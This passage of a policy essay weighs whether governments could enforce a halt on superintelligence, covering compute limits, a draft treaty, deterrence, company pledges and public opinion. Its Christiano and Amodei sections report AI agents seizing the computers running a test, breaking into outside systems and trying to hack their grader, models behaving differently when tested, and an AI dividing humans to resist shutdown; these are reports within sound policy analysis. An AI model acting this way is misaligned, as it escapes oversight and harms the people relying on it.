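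Money makes restraint harder for AI than for most of the technologies on Maas's list. Maas notes that states found it easier to abandon projects that would take a long time, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. AI developers sell every generation of their models. A government that stopped them would close a growing business with customers and shareholders, whereas ten-gigaton bombs had no commercial market.

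The physical facilities are more encouraging, because a frontier developer needs huge data centers full of specialized chips, which are easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI continues to need large facilities and equipment that governments can track. But unlike a reactor, which is recognizable even when half-built, a data center that trains AI may look much like one that updates a search engine, so inspectors would need some way to tell them apart. The facilities would also become harder to find if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models on far less hardware.

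Norms among scientists would be harder to establish for AI than they were for geoengineering, which researchers avoided when hardly anyone had built a career on it. AI already employs a great many people in prestigious, well-paid work. But a few of them have unusual power. Drago argues that talent limits the whole field because so few people can advance the frontier, and cites a billion-dollar offer from Meta that one researcher turned down. If enough of these people refused to work on superintelligence, they could slow its development considerably. Refusing would probably have more effect now than later, because their power will decline as AI takes over more of the research.

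Accidents have changed policy before, but not in ways anyone could plan. Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but much of the public took it as an argument against nuclear power altogether. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. AI Impacts is unsure how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give existing opponents a memorable example.

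A serious but limited AI accident could have a similar effect. But countries could learn from nuclear accidents because most people survived and governments could still close the remaining plants. If the first major accident with superintelligence were a permanent loss of control, nobody would get that chance. Restraint would have to come earlier, either before any accident or after a smaller one with weaker AI that people took seriously enough to act on.

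## Whether a halt could be enforced

Governments that decided to act in time would still have to find anyone who broke the rules and make them stop. This is easier for frontier AI than for most software, because training it takes thousands of specialized chips that only a few companies can make. But every year better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so a long halt would have to hold back research as well.

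### Chips, data centers and people

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors in them. TSMC relies on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips also need. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider this supply chain narrow enough to monitor and hard to copy in secret, though they note that China is building its own. Their paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a complete draft treaty.

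Large data centers are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues measure them in H100s, Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of AI hardware. Intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, and could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Governments could keep track of the critical AI researchers, because there are probably only a few hundred of them. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical researchers in total. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to build a frontier model.

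The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at about 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found the same American and Chinese shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), but their data covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total.

If the figures are about right, two governments have authority over about 90% of AI compute. The remaining 10% could still be enough to break a halt. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 12,000 of them could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. They would cost roughly $375 million at 2025 prices, which many other governments and companies could afford.

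### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues therefore want every country to join. The United States and China would begin as the only members of an Executive Council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body under the council would organize inspections and update the rules. Countries that joined would not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to those that hadn't, which would give other countries a reason to join. Taiwan could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

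The treaty would then limit how much compute anyone could use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

Further training of existing models would be capped lower, at 10²³ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would forbid training another like it. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of each operation.

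To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and declare it to the technical body. Large data centers could stay where they are, under their current owners. People with smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data center.

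Inspectors would next have to check what the chips were doing, because the treaty lets people go on using existing AI. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so a data center with slow connections could run models for customers but not train a large one. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work the owner had declared. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

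This kind of monitoring has precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and the draft treaty gets around part of this problem by counting chips instead. But in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira reports that Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, says the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues partly agree, and think secure monitoring devices inside the chips could take two to five years to develop. Until then, countries would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centers or turn the chips off. So the lack of technology makes verification more expensive and intrusive at known sites, but it is a more serious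 problem if a country has hidden some of its chips.

The draft allows inspections of suspected secret sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country. A serious flaw is that the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, which would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The two powers would still have their spies and satellites, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious.

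The most unusual part of the treaty bans research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A similar US law from 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. But Scher and colleagues admit that a few people exploring a new approach to AI on ordinary computers might escape notice.

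A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. After that, others could impose sanctions, and as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb the data centers involved, even in countries that had never signed. Before leaving, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large chip clusters.

That last rule would be the hardest to enforce against a great power. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government that left the agreement with a million H100s still running could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in 28 hours. In practice it would need longer, because real training runs are less efficient and experiments take time. If countries scrapped their chips and chip factories instead, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose to keep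 the chips so that people could keep using today's AI, even though this leaves much less warning time.

### The effect of better algorithms

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a result takes 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency grows by a factor of g a year, the time until it takes only 10²⁴ is

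log(10²⁶ / 10²⁴) / log g

With g equal to 6, this is 2 / 0.78, or about 2.6 years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate, a factor of three per year, which gives 4.2 years. The table adds two slower rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Until 10²⁴ is enough | Until 10²² is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 23 years |
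| 1.2 times | 25 years | 51 years |

Hiding a project would get easier at the same pace. Spies could probably find a project that needs 12,000 H100s today. With sixfold progress each year, the same project would need 2,000 after one year, about 330 after two and 56 after three.

Recent evidence makes this problem look worse. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed all of these. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent progress, so a limit on compute alone would not restrict the main cause of that progress.

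The reply is that improving algorithms takes researchers and compute. The sixfold estimate describes a period when thousands of well-paid researchers were working on the problem with enormous amounts of compute for experiments. A treaty that took away most of the compute and made the work illegal would presumably slow progress a great deal. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and some new methods work only at a scale that the treaty would forbid. Nobody knows whether the yearly gain would fall to 3 times or 1.2 times, and the table shows how much difference this makes.

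A sudden discovery could defeat the reply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and another advance like it might come without warning. The reply could also fail because AI can now do much of the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. But if models could substantially automate AI research, they wrote, governments would have to control how people ran them too. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research work in August 2026 suggests that the world is already close to that point, so the treaty would probably have to be stricter now than when Scher and colleagues wrote it.

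Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, partly addresses this by proposing hard caps on the compute used to run AI systems as well as to train them, enforced by law and by security features in the chips, like those in modern phones. Capping the compute used to run a finished model would limit how fast it could do research. The cap would help much less if a developer could run thousands of copies side by side, so regulators would have to treat copies that worked together as one system.

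Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm from AI that combines autonomy, generality and high intelligence, while lighter rules would encourage "Tool AI" that lacks this combination. The public would give up less than under MIRI's treaty, because companies could keep developing useful products. But the four main measures Aguirre lists do not include a ban on research, so regulators would have to keep lowering the caps as algorithms improved. After several years of sixfold gains, the caps would apply to computers that ordinary people own.

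A milder way to slow research is to restrict the compute available for it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to reserve 80% of their compute for customers and use only 20% for research and development, as Rodriguez and Cox report. A company that had been using 60% for research would lose two thirds of its capacity for experiments without losing any business. This would slow progress but not stop it, so it is better suited to pacing development than to enforcing a moratorium.

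### Prevention by threat

Some people hope that states could prevent superintelligence without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that tried to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals could start by spying on the project and corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on its power supply or cooling, and finally bomb its data centers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already roughly describes the superpowers' position, and want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack and by building data centers away from cities.

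The attraction is that no state has to trust another, but the threat has to be believable. As an invented example, suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning the race if nobody interferes. If its rival has a 90% chance of noticing the project in time and a 90% chance of then stopping it, the state's chance of winning falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.81), or about 10%. If the rival's chances of noticing and stopping the project are only 50% each, the state's chance of winning falls to about 38%, and an ambitious government might go ahead.

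Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt that the chances of successful sabotage would be high enough. A nuclear attack is obvious, but a state may not know how close a rival is to superintelligence, especially if the last steps happen quickly. It also cannot be sure that sabotage would do lasting damage. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, object to the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, whereas this plan requires a state to attack first, possibly against a nuclear power that has only trained a model, which could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

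These objections seem right about deterrence on its own. A treaty would help with both problems, because inspectors would give earlier warning and its limits on training would define what was forbidden. Deterrence could also help a treaty, since members need some way to respond to a country that openly breaks it. Kokotajlo discusses enforcing a slowdown through "mutually assured compute destruction" in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent possibility, in which the United States and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. It is unclear whether either country's military would accept this.

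### Christiano on shutting AI down

All these plans assume humans are trying to control other humans. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, asked what would happen in a harder case, where governments waited until an AI system was already acting against them. People often assume they could just turn the system off.

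The political part of Christiano's reply is that a capable system could recruit human allies, or set governments, companies and the public against one another (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). If a government then took drastic action, ordinary people might not know whether AI had caused the crisis or the government was abusing its power. Officials would need many people to cooperate quickly while the AI worked to divide them. Countries and companies that relied on AI would also hesitate to give it up while others kept using it (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

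Governments might also get little warning. Models can already recognize some tests and adjust their behavior, so a dangerous model might appear safe. Christiano describes a scenario in which AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. He also points to an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running the test. According to the Christiano lectures, this closely resembles an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or try to gain full control.

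Theft could make stopping impossible even if the AI itself never resisted. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano argues that if a company built a very powerful model and then delayed its release for safety reasons, someone might well steal the model or the methods behind it. The company would then be in a close race with a thief who might be less careful. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi 2026), Zvi adds that it seems impossible to protect a model from a determined state once it is running in commercial data centers around the world, though a company has some chance of protecting a model it keeps to itself.

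Christiano therefore wants companies to slow down now, while they still can. He means "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", while people continue to use the AI they have. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He also calls for transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination, starting immediately. He is in a hurry because he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

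His argument is a good reason to doubt plans that rely on an emergency shutdown. It is a much weaker reason to think that people could not prevent superintelligence, because a model that nobody has trained can't recruit allies or deceive inspectors. But each new generation of AI makes a later halt harder, so someone who thinks a halt is feasible in 2027 may reasonably think it won't be in 2030.

### Five years, twenty years or for ever

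Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody restrained other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the present frontier, and superintelligence might take considerably longer. They may also be too short if, as Kokotajlo thinks, slowing the United States would slow China as well.

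A worldwide treaty could last longer, but how much longer depends on research. Suppose that superintelligence would take 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, and that inspectors can reliably prevent training runs above 10²⁴. The treaty then works until algorithms become 100 times as efficient. To last T years, it has to keep the yearly gain below

100^(1/T)

For a halt to last five years, progress must be limited to a gain of about 2.5 times a year, roughly halving its pace from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3. For a halt to last twenty years, the limit is 1.26 times a year, or one doubling every three years. A five-year halt could therefore last despite a fair amount of secret or accidental progress, but a twenty-year halt would require governments to suppress nearly all of it.

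The number of operations superintelligence would take with today's methods matters just as much. If it is 10²⁸, a five-year halt could work even with sixfold progress each year, since 6⁵ is less than 10,000. If it is only 10²⁵, the halt would need to keep progress below about 1.6-fold a year. Nobody knows the number, and a new approach to AI might make operations a poor measure of danger.

This casts serious doubt on the claim that no feasible choice could delay superintelligence by five years, at least if the United States and China both want a halt and begin before AI can do most research by itself. A delay of twenty years is possible but much less certain. No enforcement plan can guarantee that superintelligence is never built, because every later government would have to keep enforcing it, and a single failure could be enough for someone to build it. MIRI's treaty would last only until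 researchers had a long record of solving safety problems, and might then allow a closely monitored international project to go ahead.

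## Whether there is political will to stop or slow

A five-year halt looks enforceable only if the United States and China both want one, and at the end of 2026 neither government does. But the heads of several frontier developers have publicly asked for a slowdown, and in June the US government forced a company to withdraw its two most advanced models. As the risks become more visible, the responses of companies, governments and voters are evidence of whether the payoffs override restraint.

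### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. When people called for a pause in 2023, he saw little sense in one because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had started to speed up AI research and because agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

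His plan has three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they supervise. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments because antitrust law might forbid such a deal. Democratic governments would then try to reach mutually verifiable agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

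Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of ability, not to halt development. He thought developers could do this by coordinating, without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. Those conditions make the plan much easier to support, so support for it is weak evidence of what anyone would sacrifice.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law on November 30 that would require developers to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers could block models they found unsafe, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A new model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days. Regulators could also stop the training or release of any model above a certain level of ability if its safeguards were inadequate, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic,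 vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove the first objection but leave the other two. If the head of a leading developer opposes even a universal pause, his opposition makes one harder to achieve.

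His own proposal could nevertheless lead to a halt. If regulators could block any model whose safeguards lagged behind its abilities, and safety research made no progress, they would have to keep blocking new models until it did.

### What the companies did

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier AI and promised to give evaluators the same access. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

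OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold while it built new safeguards, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman also said he would delay taking OpenAI public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, though OpenAI was losing more than $10 billion a quarter and may have had other reasons to wait.

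Anthropic has done more since September. From mid-October it gave six METR researchers access similar to that of its staff, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to safety and alignment, and postponed the main training of its next frontier model from November to January. Zvi thinks the evaluators' access falls short of what Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because both companies want to protect trade secrets.

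Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, the delay uses up almost half of that lead. It would use up 12% to 23% of America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at no more than six to twelve months. The delay is therefore riskier for Anthropic's position among American developers than for America's position against China.

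The company also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. Suppose that a developer finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and can make no progress on the next one until the wait ends. A 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle to 134 days and slow the developer by about 10%, compared with 210 days and 43% for a 90-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating".

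Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing stronger models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, although Hassabis had supported pacing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November and later paused further frontier releases until it gets better at detecting misuse. Developers may have trained some of these models before Amodei's first essay, so the releases are weaker evidence of bad faith than they look. New training runs are a better test of whether a company has slowed down.

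Anthropic's earlier conduct is a reason for doubt. Its original safety policy, from 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, and was supposed to bind the company when stopping was inconvenient. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The delay nine months later was voluntary, and Anthropic could reverse it at any time.

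Michael Parekh notes in the newsletter *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on news of the delay. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought that a safer company would be worth more. One day's trading does not show that they would accept a year's delay.

Alexandr Wang's criticism of the industry's belief in inevitability is weaker evidence of restraint than any of the evidence above, because he could make it without giving up any training runs.

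### Whom a slowdown would serve

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their lead. In 2025, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," Semafor reporter Rachyl Jones wrote in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules to suit itself. After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told developers to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

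Karpf thinks Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that lock in everyone's current position. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video startup Argil, fears that companies with large legal teams will write the rules and shut out newcomers. A $50 million audit, for example, would cost Anthropic about 0.3% of its quarterly revenue but could ruin a startup.

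This is a serious objection to rules for the whole industry, but less so to rules for frontier models, because a startup that cannot afford an audit cannot afford to train such a model either. A slowdown also gives the companies behind the leader a chance to catch up, unless the rules slow them too. The charge is therefore most plausible when a leading company calls for costly paperwork across the industry, and least plausible when it delays its own training while its rivals continue theirs.

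Anthropic's lobbying is stronger evidence for the critics than its delay is. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was one the industry drafted in October. It would have overridden some state AI laws and prevented the government from blocking dangerous models unless they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei argues for the opposite on both points in his November essay, and he promises to make such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and seeing whether Anthropic publicly supports it.

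Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so official approval could make reckless development look safe. Their criticism would apply even if every company were sincere.

The inevitability argument depends less on whether the companies are selfish than on whether selfishness always favours speed. Sacks's own point about liability suggests it doesn't. If fear of lawsuits makes a developer more careful, a law that increased its liability could make it more careful still.

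### Trump and Congress

President Trump rejected the September proposal within a day, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins" and blaming the warnings on "negative forces". He then wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Trump later said America led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If so, Anthropic's six-week delay could not have put China ahead, and the government could have required the same delay of every American developer without the country losing its lead.

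Some members of Congress want more than a delay. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

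The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections improved the chances of some AI law passing. But Trump can veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of the votes in both chambers. If everyone votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so a ban would need many Republicans as well as nearly every Democrat. A ban is therefore unlikely while Trump is president and opposes one, but it remains possible because he could change his mind or voters could elect someone who disagrees with him.

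On September 29 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to appoint an internal team to check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor would also check the monitoring, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It also does not establish a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

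According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. Each will also aim to have its board committee meet by the January deadline. A government group called the Super Intelligence Force is due to report on the risks and opportunities at about the same time. Trump announced the group on October 4 and gave it 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

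These measures could catch dangerous behavior before a release, and having auditors already inside the companies would make it easier for a government to slow development later. But the accord doesn't limit how capable a model anyone may build, so a company could meet every deadline and still develop superintelligence as fast as it can.

### The June shutdown

The same government had already shown that it could withdraw a frontier model from use within hours. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone, as the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* describes.

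Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and officials feared that attackers could use it. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. In late June the government allowed over 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos again. Access to Fable returned on July 1, after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use, coordinate with the government on future models, and submit those models for testing before release.

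Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and an order Trump had signed ten days earlier made government reviews of new models voluntary. The department used export controls instead. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, under pressure from the administration. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice, although officials had not published the rules. Companies therefore cannot know in advance what would lead to another shutdown, so this is a poor model for lasting policy.

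The shutdown is strong evidence that a government can control even companies this rich. Anthropic was then worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public, so it had a lot to lose. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It complied the same day the request became an order.

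Stopping superintelligence would be harder. Officials restricted who could use two finished models, but they did not forbid Anthropic from training a better one. A developer that cannot sell a model can still use it for research while its money lasts. The government also acted against a specific danger from hackers, which fitted its existing views on national security. Trump would have to accept a very different argument before he used the same power against superintelligence. An American order also cannot stop Chinese developers.

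### China's answer

China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering. The state-run newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI, as The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports. Both were reacting not only to the slowdown Amodei proposed but also to his call for the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. His plan would have required China to slow down while its rival worked to stay ahead, so China's response is weak evidence of whether it would accept equal limits.

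The Chinese government has also rejected a general slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. It worries about AI in the hands of its enemies, and on September 14 it updated its AI safety framework. The rules aim to protect the political system and critical infrastructure, and do not hold back Chinese developers.

Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. The two governments agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents and hold another round of talks on AI's risks and benefits by November. Afterwards Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes",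 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it does not slow AI development. It is still more than the two countries had before, and officials who already discuss incidents could more easily begin to discuss limits. Neither government has offered to hold back if the other does. If both wanted a halt and feared only that the other would cheat, one would expect at least that offer.

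### What the public wants

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signers want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks.

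The institute also surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. However, the institute was campaigning for a ban, and few people will say they want something dangerous before it is shown to be safe. The question also made caution seem to have no downside.

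In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants America to stay ahead in technology. It asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. People preferred the rules by 80% to 9%. But the question didn't specify how much slower development would be, and someone might accept a delay of months but not one of decades.

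The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, tested the argument about foreign competition in June 2024. It asked about 1,000 Americans to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose caution. The wording favoured that answer by describing the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who fear China could have chosen it without being willing to let China get there first.

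All three polls came before the incidents of 2026, and none included a question about what people would give up to get a halt. They are good evidence that an American politician could support strict rules without defying public opinion, but much weaker evidence that voters would reward anyone for it, since people often tell pollsters they support a policy and then vote based on other issues.

Voters have put more direct pressure on data centers. Many communities are trying to block them, and candidates from both parties distanced themselves from the projects before the midterms, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Most of the opposition is about electricity bills, water and farmland rather than superintelligence, but it could still slow superintelligence down by limiting the compute available to companies. However, companies can often build somewhere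 else, and cheaper electricity might win over many opponents.

### Two ways to read the record

One reading is that restraint grows as the risk becomes visible. In 2023 hardly any developer wanted to slow down. After a few alarming incidents in 2026, the heads of several leading developers said they wanted to, two companies delayed training, and the White House obtained promises of outside audits. On this reading, worse incidents will bring stronger measures, including some that cost companies a lot.

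The other reading is that incentives override restraint whenever it requires a real sacrifice. Companies have accepted delays of weeks but not months, and governments have agreed to talks, hotlines and voluntary audits. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally before it had ever had to give up much to keep it. On this reading, companies will keep making concessions only while those concessions are too small to change who wins.

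The two readings predict different things for the coming months.

| Event | If restraint grows with visible risk | If incentives win |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next training run | Anthropic waits past January if its safety work is not finished | Training starts in January or soon after, finished or not |
| Audits under the accord | Auditors find problems and companies hold back models | Companies meet the deadlines but release on schedule |
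| A bill with a 60- to 90-day wait | Developers lobby for it | Developers praise the idea and weaken the bill |
| A rival takes the lead | Companies keep their waiting periods | Companies shorten or drop them |

Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied by January. A start in January would prove little if the safety work had gone well, so the last two rows are the better tests.

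So far the second reading fits the companies better. Almost everything they gave up voluntarily was small compared with their lead or their revenue, and the most expensive interruption of the year, the withdrawal of Fable 5, was not voluntary. But the withdrawal also suggests that the second reading does not always hold, because the government was willing to hurt a leading American company in a race that Trump says America must win. Officials already understood and cared about the risk involved. Trump does not yet see superintelligence as that kind of risk, and says that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen".

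## Planning for safety on the assumption that superintelligence is coming

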